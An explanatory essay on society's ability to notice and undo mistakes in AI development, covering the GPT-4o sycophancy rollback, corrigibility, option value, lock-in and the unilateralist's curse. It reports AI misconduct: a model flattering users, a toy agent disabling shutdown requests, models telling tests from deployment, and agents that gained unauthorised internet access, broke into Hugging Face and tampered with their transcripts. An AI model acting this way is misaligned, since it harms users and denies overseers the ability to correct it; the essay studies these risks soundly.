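# Keeping the development of advanced AI correctable by society

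## What it means for AI development to be correctable

Correctability is a society's ability to notice a mistake in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), object to it, get a decision on it and undo it in time. The mistake may be in how a company trains a model, when it releases one, or what rules a government writes. People who study correctability assume that such mistakes will happen and look for ways to keep them from becoming permanent. Some of their ideas come from political philosophy, and others from the study of older technologies such as cars and power stations.

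A mistake gets corrected only if someone notices it, someone says so, someone with authority acts on the complaint, and a fix is still feasible by then.

### One mistake, from launch to rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them on in impulsive plans. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), provisionally attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. One of the changes was a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which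 can favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The correction failed when OpenAI decided to launch anyway, which it later described as "the wrong call". Automated tests had looked good, a small trial group of users had seemed to like the new model, and nothing in the launch process measured sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust its metrics over its testers.

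The second attempt went better. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday users' feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions several journalists who were looking to write about it. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

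The flattering model would have stayed in use if any one of these steps had failed. Trial users had liked it, so a milder version of the same fault might have gone unnoticed for months. If users had noticed the fault but not complained, managers would have had no reason to look again. At launch, the people in charge heard an objection and discounted it, and the flawed model was released. The rollback worked because OpenAI ran the model as its own service and still had the previous version. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, a rollback would not have reached the copies people had already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that developers cannot recall such models after release.

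In the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI judged its own mistake. Users could complain, but the company made the decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades governance arrangements on this point. Its top grade requires an outside authority with statutory power to correct or halt a system, and evidence that the authority has used that power. Correction through voluntary compliance or internal mechanisms counts as "strained", one grade above failure. The rollback was fast, but it would probably still be graded "strained".

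### Correctable societies and corrigible machines

Corrigibility differs from the correctability of AI development because it is a property of an AI system. A corrigible system accepts correction or shutdown by people. Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigible goals as those that allow changes people request through designated channels.

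Making an AI system accept correction is hard because almost any goal gives the system an incentive to keep that goal, since it is less likely to achieve an aim it stops pursuing. In Hudson's toy example, an agent heading for a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. If the designer only penalises refusals, the agent does best by detouring to a button that disables the requests, and if the designer rewards acceptance, it does best by triggering shutdowns on purpose.

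Even a solution to corrigibility would leave open who uses the designated channel for correcting an AI, and for what purpose. A company with perfectly obedient AI could ignore every outside objection, and the AI would then help it carry out its mistake. A society can therefore have many corrigible machines and still be unable to correct itself. The opposite could also happen, with regulators ordering a shutdown and the system finding a way around the order. Corrigibility mainly affects whether people can undo a decision. In the GPT-4o case, the model did not resist, and the problem was a decision that people made.

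Writers have not agreed on the vocabulary. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies "correctability" to an AI system together with its human overseers. It points out that silent drift can be worse than a fault present from the start, since nobody may notice it. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) extends "corrigibility" to citizens, as a civic skill. The older literature on technology discusses corrigible decisions, which belong under correctability.

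### Popper and Collingridge

The political side of the idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought political theory should replace the question "Who should rule?" with the question of how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage". He supported democracy because voters can remove a government without bloodshed. He did not think the majority is always right, and he wanted other powers to balance that of the rulers.

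Popper also recommended reforming one institution at a time and watching the results, so that a society can notice its mistakes. After a sweeping reform, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. He argued that authoritarian planners make this harder for themselves by silencing critics, whose feedback they need. How far this applies to AI is debatable, because the public does not vote on who runs an AI company and people disagree about who should hold power over the technology.

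David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, took Popper's premise that any decision may turn out wrong and applied it to technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes what he called the dilemma of control. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, but usually they lack either the knowledge or the ability. At an early stage, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car, which was easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could foresee smog or leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too.

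Since Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, he advised people to choose decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision highly corrigible when a mistake in it "can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and when the resulting damage is small and people can undo it quickly and at little expense. The GPT-4o update met most of these conditions. OpenAI recognised the fault within about two days of the full rollout and took roughly one more day to restore the old model. But the rollback could not take back what the flattering version had already told people, and nobody has measured the damage from that.

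Croy objects that no one can know early on what must be given up for such flexibility. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of Collingridge's work. His other remedies included keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, managing its entrenchment and reducing experts' dogmatism.

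*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of risk management, concludes that experience refutes the extreme form of the dilemma. Regulators can often understand the risk of a new technology before they understand the technology itself, as when a novel engine emits familiar pollutants. Civil aviation and nuclear power stay fairly safe because engineers and operators have built precaution into the equipment and daily routines. Societies have struggled more with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, technologies whose effects depend on how people respond to them, and diffuse fields whose technologies have little in common besides a name. The article puts AI in the last group.

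The *International AI Safety Report* describes a present-day "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Waiting for proof leaves society exposed, while acting early can entrench measures that do not work. Correctability therefore also requires that someone be able to undo premature regulation.

### Why AI may be a special case

Unlike a car, an AI system can help people correct the technology it belongs to. People can use it to find faults, draft objections, assess disputes and carry out repairs, so AI can strengthen or weaken every step of its own correction.

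*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) looks at science, where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) now write and review papers. These agents can re-check published claims continuously, which no human journal could manage. But they can also build on one another's output so fast that an early error spreads before anyone examines it. Agents that run on the same underlying model tend to share its errors, so agreement among a hundred of them may be little better evidence than one review. Törnberg's remedies include reviewers from different operators and model families, independent appeals, and a scientific record that links each correction to later work that relies on the faulty claim.

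Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that the gravest safety failure may be the gradual erosion of society's capacity to detect, contest and correct errors, rather than any single catastrophic output. This erosion can come from overreliance, when a system is right often enough that users stop checking it. It can also come from what they call fictional human oversight, where a reviewer signs off on the machine's recommendations without the time, evidence or authority to reject them. AI-generated text can also pollute the evidence needed to detect errors, as it fills the sources that people and later models consult.

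Their paper is a perspective piece that presents no new measurements, and the evidence for its claims is uneven. Experiments show that people often accept wrong AI recommendations, but Kasneci and Kasneci treat the claims about polluted sources only as early warning signs. They also propose ways to measure how well errors are caught and corrected. An organisation could plant known errors in the material under review and count how many its reviewers catch, or track the average time from a fault to its detection and repair. A high approval rate alone would be weak evidence that review works, because it could result from either an excellent model or an inattentive reviewer.

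Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, looks at the same problem in institutions. Drawing on 72 works about technology policy and organisational learning, he derives five conditions for what he calls collective learning capacity. Institutions must recognise and retain relevant knowledge, and pass it on to one another. They must protect people who raise serious challenges. At least one body must have the authority to order a correction, and a workable alternative must still exist. The conditions about knowledge correspond to noticing, and the rest to objecting, deciding and undoing.

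Two imaginary hospitals show why the conditions have to be met together. In one, an oversight committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. In the other, switching to a different system would be easy, but no one has a duty to consider a well-founded complaint, so both hospitals keep a faulty system. Tran adds that correction does not have to end in withdrawing the system. A body has done its job if it hears a challenge, gives its reasons for keeping the system and leaves the decision open to revision. The five conditions are theoretical proposals, and the national indicators Tran surveys largely do not measure how correction works in practice.

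Correction can also happen without changing the AI system. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) takes the available AI as given and examines what society can change. Society can make a harmful use harder (avoidance), stop the use from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). Against election manipulation, for instance, a government might criminalise interference, fund tools that detect AI-made content, and in an extreme case rerun the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. The paper describes adaptation as a cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, put it in place and measure whether it worked, and it defines resilience as the capacity to keep that cycle going. AI strains this capacity because the technology changes fast and its harms often arise indirectly. Even for smoking, a simpler case, the response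 took decades after the dangers were widely understood.

### Four proposals

Distributed power means that several independent parties can check, refuse or object to what the others do with AI. It protects society's ability to object and to make decisions. The parties might be regulators, employees with legal protection for whistleblowing, or outside evaluators (independent organisations that test a developer's models or safety measures). Distributed power matters most for frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest current capability, because few outsiders can see what these companies are doing.

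Open scientific exchange means publishing methods, results, data or models so that people outside the producing organisation can test them. It mainly helps people notice mistakes, but it can also make mistakes harder to undo. For example, releasing an open-weight model gives thousands of outsiders their own copies, which lets them look for faults but also means nobody can withdraw the model if they find a fault.

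A third proposal would defend public discussion against synthetic content, which is text, images, audio and video made by AI, including messages from automated accounts that pose as people. This would protect people's ability to object, since officials who cannot tell real complaints from manufactured ones may ignore both. It would also help people notice problems, because fakes give public figures an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated. The tools include watermarks (hidden or statistical signals that let software recognise AI output), provenance records (signed data attached to a file, recording its origin and changes), and proof of personhood (a check that an account belongs to a real human).

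Keeping decisions reversible guards against lock-in, a state in which changing a decision, a value or a distribution of power has become impossible or prohibitively difficult. In practice, this can involve ordinary precautions. Tran regards three things as good evidence that a way out exists: a tested migration to another system, a funded continuity plan, and staff who still know how to work without the supplier. Tran considers a termination clause in a contract weaker evidence. Staged release, where a company widens access to a model gradually, also helps by allowing more time to undo a decision.

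### What different kinds of evidence can establish

These proposals rest on very different kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments, such as the example of the two hospitals, can show that an arrangement has a gap, but not how often real institutions have one. Historical cases show what institutions did under pressure, but the technologies differed from AI, and a good record can mislead. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that a few decades with few deaths may be too short to prove that people are managing a rare catastrophic risk well.

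Experiments can isolate a cause by comparing groups that differ in one respect, such as people who see a label on an AI-made image and people who don't, but the same people may behave differently online outside the experiment. Technical tests can measure how often a detector recognises a watermark after someone edits the text, but only for the edits the testers tried. Safety tests of AI models have a similar weakness. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that test results before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment.

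Observational studies can count what companies publish or how often outsiders find faults, but they don't establish causes. Case reports, which follow a single objection from start to finish, are the closest thing to direct evidence of correction. They are poor evidence of how often correction happens, because mistakes that nobody notices never become cases. Tran advises readers of case reports to distinguish a mandate from its use. A law that creates an oversight body shows who is responsible, but only the body's decisions show how it works. Where records of those decisions are missing, the capacity for correction is unknown rather than absent. A reversal after a complaint may also have had another cause, such as a budget cut. The link between users' complaints and the GPT-4o rollback looks solid, but most of what is known about it comes from OpenAI.

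## Theoretical arguments for keeping decisions reversible

The economic case for reversible decisions began with a question about wild land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should build on such land, given that it cannot restore the wilderness afterwards. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. The owner can build now or wait. Nobody knows yet whether the land will be worth more developed or wild, but the answer will be clear by the start of the next period. An owner who has built is stuck with the result, while one who has waited can still pick the better use. Economists call the value of that later choice option value:

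option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

E is the average over possible futures. The owner gets the left-hand amount on average if she chooses after learning the answer, and the right-hand amount if she must choose a use today. The difference is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns, and it doesn't depend on her disliking risk. The difference is zero if waiting brings no useful information or if she can no longer act on it. A positive option value doesn't always mean she should wait, since she may lose income from the building in the meantime.

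Fisher shows that the same mathematics describes a company's decision about when to build a factory, which resembles an option to buy a share at a fixed price. Analysts often leave out option value by treating the expected future benefit as certain, and Fisher admits he has done this himself.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering permanently handing a public service to an AI system. In this invented example, the move has a 0.7 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.3 probability of losing 200. The expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, so on average the commitment is worth making. If the government could learn the outcome beforehand, it would commit only in the good case, and the expected value would be 0.7 × 100 = 70. The option value is the difference, 60.

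People usually find out whether a decision was a mistake only after they have committed to it. Let q be the probability that they catch a mistake and undo it in time, and assume that undoing it eliminates the loss. Being able to reverse the decision is then worth 0.3 × 200 × q, or 60q. But the government has to keep the old system running and its staff in practice. If that costs 15, reversibility is worthwhile only when q is above 0.25.

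Correcting a mistake takes four steps: noticing it, objecting to it, deciding to reverse it and undoing it. If each step has a 0.8 probability of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the probability q that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

| Arrangement | q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible commitment | 0 | 10 |
| Reversible, every step at 0.8 | 0.41 | 19.6 |
| Reversible, one step at 0.4 | 0.20 | 7.3 |

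One weak step can make reversibility a bad investment. If the other three steps are at 0.8, the weak one has to reach about 0.49 before reversibility is worth the investment. So a government that spends heavily on detecting faults, but has no office that must answer complaints, may be worse off than one that never invested in reversibility. It is usually better to repair the weak step than to give up on reversibility, if the repair is cheap enough.

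The example makes two assumptions that favor reversibility. The first is that a correction removes all the damage, which was not true of the GPT-4o rollback. If half the loss remains, the benefit falls to 30q and q has to exceed 0.5. The second is that nobody mistakenly reverses a good decision. Each percentage point of that risk reduces the gain by 0.7, so with q at 0.41, a false-alarm rate of about 14% would eliminate it.

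Option value can also be a reason not to hold back a technology. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. A government that forces companies to make such investments also gives up an option, and it may learn later that the rule was pointless.

### Can anyone know the price in advance?

All of these calculations depend on estimates. Collingridge recommended easily corrected decisions because early prediction is so hard, but Croy thinks the same difficulty undermines the advice. The cost of staying flexible depends on the cost of monitoring, the cost of errors and the time it takes to correct them. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for car exhaust, because nobody knew that exhaust would be a problem. A developer can't spend its whole budget on catching errors, and without estimates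 it can't tell how much spending is enough.

Croy also doubts that the inevitability of mistakes proves much, since the mistakes may be rare or trivial. When a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible route can be reasonable. The advice to "keep your options open" is also vaguer than it sounds, because every decision closes some options and opens others. Judging whether a decision keeps the useful ones takes some ability to predict.

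Collingridge partly answered this by arguing that one can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system itself, without predicting what its surroundings will do to it. For instance, a city can check whether it still has a working paper process without knowing how its AI system will fail. That seems right, but the city learns only that it could switch back. Whether the paper process is worth its annual cost still depends on how often the AI system fails and how badly.

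Croy's own, modest remedy is for developers who know very little to pursue several approaches and make sure that some are easy to correct. As they learn more, they can stop pursuing several at once and make a better-informed choice. With most technologies, people know something but not everything anyway. For example, they could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908.

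Political scientists have developed another answer, called intelligent trial and error. They argue that no person or organisation can work out a complex decision correctly in advance, so it is sensible to compare a few options, try one and adjust it with experience. Nobody needs to know the cost of reversibility beforehand, because small trials reveal it, along with the predictive knowledge that Croy says is missing. For example, a hospital that runs an AI system on one ward for six months learns how often the system fails and what it costs to keep the old procedure available.

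But trial and error is an answer to Croy only where the trials are small and slow enough to learn from, and where people survive the errors. Problems take time to show up. Asbestos workers, for example, developed lung cancer only decades after exposure. Someone has to pay for collecting the data, the people affected need a place to argue with those in charge, and those in charge need a reason to listen. Running many trials at once leaves less attention for each. Scaling up too soon has the same effect, as when the nuclear industry sold very large reactors before it had much experience with smaller ones.

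### Mistakes that allow no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues that the last condition fails for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he describes a "first critical try" at running a system that could kill everyone if its builders made a mistake. He compares the builders' position to the early decades of neural networks, when most researchers used a fragile mathematical function because nobody had discovered that a much simpler one worked better. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence quickly if they had a textbook from the future, but that without one they will be relying on fragile methods on the first critical try.

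His later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), takes its examples from engineering and war. NASA's engineers knew they could never repair the Viking 1 lander by hand once it was on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, so the engineers had no way to correct the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

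The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes a broader argument about technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology cannot be un-invented. Suppose anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics research would only have delayed the discovery, and a single person in each of a few hundred cities might have been enough to bring civilisation down.

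Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today, states can't reliably stop every dangerous individual or solve global problems together, and some people would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

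People can also invent a technology that destroys civilization without meaning any harm. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. In 1945, scientists had relied on calculations to rule out the possibility that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Those calculations were correct, but if they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to correct the mistake.

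For mistakes like these, q is zero, but how many mistakes in AI development are like this is a separate question. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that almost anything can count as a critical try. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water gets no second chance if it is poisoned, but this is no reason to worry, because it almost certainly isn't. The argument therefore also needs the premise that failure is reasonably likely. People also learn from less than catastrophic failures, and they have got some hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising where less was at stake.

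Carlsmith adds that some critical tries may be avoidable. In the most familiar scenario, a single AI system could take over the world if it tried. People can try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. A takeover by many systems acting together would be harder to rule out, especially if people rely on some AI systems to restrain others. If systems seized power separately and over a long period, people would have more time to notice and respond to each case.

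Readers discussed the same issue in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Some quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a great deal from experiments before anything critical happens. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he never denied this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. One reader compared the exchange to an artist asking whether this month's sales will cover the rent and being told only that selling paintings brings in money. The comparison seems fair, but nobody has the measurements that would settle the dispute.

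An incident from 2026 partly supports each side. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal AI agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People survived and learned from it, as Carlsmith would expect. But the agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done, so the fault extended to the means of correcting it, as it did with Viking 1.

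The no-second-try objection is therefore a reason to sort decisions by whether people could undo a mistake, and reversibility can still be useful where they could. Where they couldn't, money is better spent on making the mistake less likely. In the worked example, spending 15 on prevention pays if it lowers the chance of failure by more than five percentage points, from 0.30 to below 0.25. If the loss were the end of civilisation instead of 200, a far smaller reduction would justify the spending.

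The objection also strengthens Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting. A company that delays launching a dangerous system can still launch it next year, but once it launches, it may be unable to reverse the decision. Getting everyone to wait is difficult, however. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten years of study to resolve the uncertainty. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

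Bostrom thinks that halting technology is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He recommends slowing the most dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the threats. For a general solution, though, he looks to worldwide surveillance and much stronger global governance. Both would be very hard to reverse, so adopting them to prevent one kind of permanent error could cause another.

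### How AI could make an arrangement permanent

No government has ever made itself permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The essay is mostly about what would be feasible rather than what is likely.

An institution would have to preserve its aims. Written constitutions leave gaps, and nobody can ask their authors about new cases. An institution with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that understands the original aims and consult it about any new question. Error-correcting codes would keep the stored copy exact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

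A dominant institution would need staff to carry out its aims. Human officials and soldiers have purposes of their own and sometimes refuse orders. AI systems could do all the necessary work instead, if someone had learned how to give them the intended goals. According to the essay, learning this is probably possible with enough time and effort, because the systems would need to be only about as capable as people and the institution could use slow and expensive methods.

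The institution's AI staff would also have to stay loyal as they learned new things. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, tested state, have several copies vote on important decisions, and use systems exposed to less new information to supervise the others. If some argument kept changing the systems' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it. This could let an incoherent set of values survive because nobody was allowed to examine it.

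Finally, the institution would have to withstand threats from outsiders. If it already had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people and watch anyone who might threaten it.

Past regimes fell because foreign powers invaded, leaders died, new technologies changed people's values, or soldiers sided with a rebellion. These crude ways of correcting a bad government often worked when the official ones had failed. At each step of the argument, some of them disappear. It is unclear how much each one mattered. For example, the essay cites an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer without ageing.

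The essay presents its claims about preserving information and resisting disruption as solid, and its claims about loyalty over long periods as less certain. It considers stability for millions of years on Earth especially feasible, since an institution willing to accept complete stagnation could avoid most causes of change. The weakest point is arguably the essay's assumption that somebody gains uncontested dominance in the first place. Whether a small group could do so, for example through an AI-enabled coup, is a separate question.

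The argument matters for correctability even if nothing lasts a million years. A government that replaced most of its officials with obedient AI could close off objections for decades. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could first secure itself for a few decades and then use that time to extend its hold, so there might never be an obvious moment to object.

### Less time to correct mistakes

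Even when a mistake is reversible, people need time to reverse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, on matters ranging from new weapons to the rights of digital beings, and could not always leave them to future AI systems.

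Chan and colleagues examine how such an acceleration might start. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, producing better systems that do still more research. This loop has begun to form. Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of its research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and that the share had reached 26% by August.

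Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the benefit of extra research labour relative to how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Using averages from those estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

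The calculation assumes full automation, which hasn't happened yet, and also that r stays high and nothing else slows progress. For two of the three research areas, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1. The data come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may make r look higher than it is, though the estimates leave out some kinds of improvement that would raise it. Shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs could also slow the loop. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers remain divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible, and many reject the idea.

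The argument from speed holds even if AI progress accelerates less than tenfold. Suppose a legislature takes 18 months to respond to a harmful AI product. At twice today's pace, the technology would advance in that time as much as it now does in three years. At ten times today's pace, it would advance as much as it now does in 15 years. In the worked example, a faster pace lowers the chance that a fix is still feasible, and therefore lowers q, even if people notice problems and object to them as well as before.

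AI could speed up some corrections too. Chan and colleagues expect that defenders might keep pace with attackers in cybersecurity, which is largely digital. Keeping pace is harder in biology, since a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to one person at a time. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise and opportunities they need to find faults.

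Noticing problems is already difficult because companies use new models internally before anyone outside sees them. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan told reporters that companies had not always switched on their safeguards for these models. He also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable".

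If people can't make correction much faster, they can prepare more of it beforehand. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how far they have automated their research, that governments draw up emergency plans, and that both develop ways to slow or pause the research. OpenAI has already paused training, so a pause is plausible. But legal safeguards can take years to set up, and a government that starts only when the acceleration is obvious may finish too late. The power to slow research could also be abused, for example to hold back every company except a favoured one.

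### When to lock something in

Some arrangements are worth making hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests basic human rights and a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation as examples. A society may also need some lasting rules to stop anyone from locking in something worse. For example, if a single election could abolish all later ones, voters would have no later election in which to reverse that choice.

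Locking in a decision gives up little if no plausible discovery would change it, because waiting then has no option value. Protecting a society's ability to remove its rulers seems to meet this test, since it is hard to imagine what the society could learn that would make it glad to have lost that ability. Safety tests, licensing rules and ways of training AI don't meet it, since a society could easily learn that a particular one was a mistake. Locking in can also be useful because it binds people. Rival states might accept a treaty only if neither could later back out, and the essay speculates that they could jointly build AI systems to enforce such a compromise.

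The essay's most promising suggestion is an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would protect the means of correction while leaving policies open to change. But the same techniques could also protect a ruler's personal preferences, and whoever builds the institution decides which routes are approved.

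## Theoretical arguments for concentrated and distributed power

Deciding who may approve a change, and who may make one without asking, means deciding how to distribute power. Proposals to distribute power over AI often conflate letting many parties act with letting many parties object, so that nobody can go ahead alone. Publishing a powerful model's weights lets thousands of people act but gives none of them a say in what the rest do. A licensing board with members from several institutions gives each member a say, perhaps without letting any of them run the model. These arrangements can have opposite effects on the risk of a mistake.

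### Five judges

Suppose five scientists each know how to make a dangerous virus, and each has to judge whether publishing the method would do more good than harm. Publishing would in fact do more harm, but each scientist independently has a 10% chance of judging otherwise. If any of them can publish alone, the method stays secret only if all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. There is therefore about a 41% chance that at least one of them publishes it.

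*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this effect. If N judges each err independently with probability p, the chance of harm is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic judge decides for everyone. In 1859 many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Only one of them, the grazier Thomas Austin, had to think it harmless, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

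The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more people become able to act. With 50 judges, the harm is almost certain. If a thousand people can act and each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging, there is still a 63% chance that at least one will. Much of the worry about releasing the weights of dangerous models rests on this arithmetic, which doesn't include people who want to do harm.

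Under majority rule, the harmful act goes ahead only if at least three of the five judges are wrong, which happens 0.9% of the time. If each judge has a veto, all five have to be wrong, which happens once in 100,000 cases. But vetoes also block good acts, and would block 41% of them if each judge were as likely to mistake a good act for a harmful one as the reverse. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the same curse in reverse, and their example is the United Nations Security Council, where five members have vetoes.

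One rule between majority rule and a single veto requires two objections to block an act. Under it, harmful acts go ahead about 0.05% of the time, and good ones fail about 8% of the time. If harmful and good proposals are equally common, the best rule depends on how many times worse it is to let a harmful act through than to block a good one. Majority rule is best up to 9 times worse, the two-objection rule from 9 to 729 times, and a single veto above that. Few decisions about AI have a ratio above 729, but the ones that allow no second try may.

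A society that can easily undo a harmful act can let more people act without permission. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse still applies in a milder form, since people waste effort undoing mistakes and may not notice the harm in time.

### Objecting without permission

Objecting can itself be a unilateral act. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was a bad idea. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which tells people to act alone less often, and under it Ellsberg should probably have kept quiet. They concede that mavericks have often brought about what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their principle.

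"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives several answers to the objection that people who defied their group have often done good. People may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, but that would not make the curse useful everywhere. And a potential leaker who imagines putting the decision to a vote could include outsiders, who might well have wanted Daniel Ellsberg to leak the Pentagon Papers.

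The last answer seems the most useful for AI. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous can report it confidentially to a regulator instead of staying silent or publishing its weights. A single person can still raise the alarm, but someone else decides how to respond.

People who can't hold a vote can still protect themselves from the curse by asking why nobody else has acted. In the model used by Bostrom and his co-authors, the value of an act and the errors in judging it both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If two agents could each act alone, each should do so only if the value looks higher than 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. Commenters on *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* likewise distinguish naive agents from ones who learn from other people's behaviour. Asking this question helps only if a person knows roughly how many others had the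 same opportunity, and it requires more self-doubt than most people have.

### When the judges share their mistakes

Majority rule and vetoes do so well in the example because the judges err independently. Suppose instead that all five get advice from AI systems built on the same model. On half the questions they all adopt the model's answer, which is wrong 10% of the time. On the rest they judge for themselves, as before. The table shows how often a harmful act goes ahead.

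| Rule | No shared answers | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge can act alone | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Majority decides | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| Any judge can veto | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

Shared answers make it less dangerous to let any one judge act alone, because five judges who always agree act as one. But they weaken the safeguards, majority rule and the veto, far more. When half the answers are shared, the risk is about six times as high under majority rule and 5,000 times as high under the veto. When all the answers are shared, the voting rule makes no difference. The figure of one half is invented, but even when only one fifth of the answers are shared, the risk under majority rule triples.

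Counting the institutions that can object isn't enough to show how well society is protected, because a regulator, a court and an outside evaluator that all rely on the same model to read the evidence may give little more protection than one of them would.

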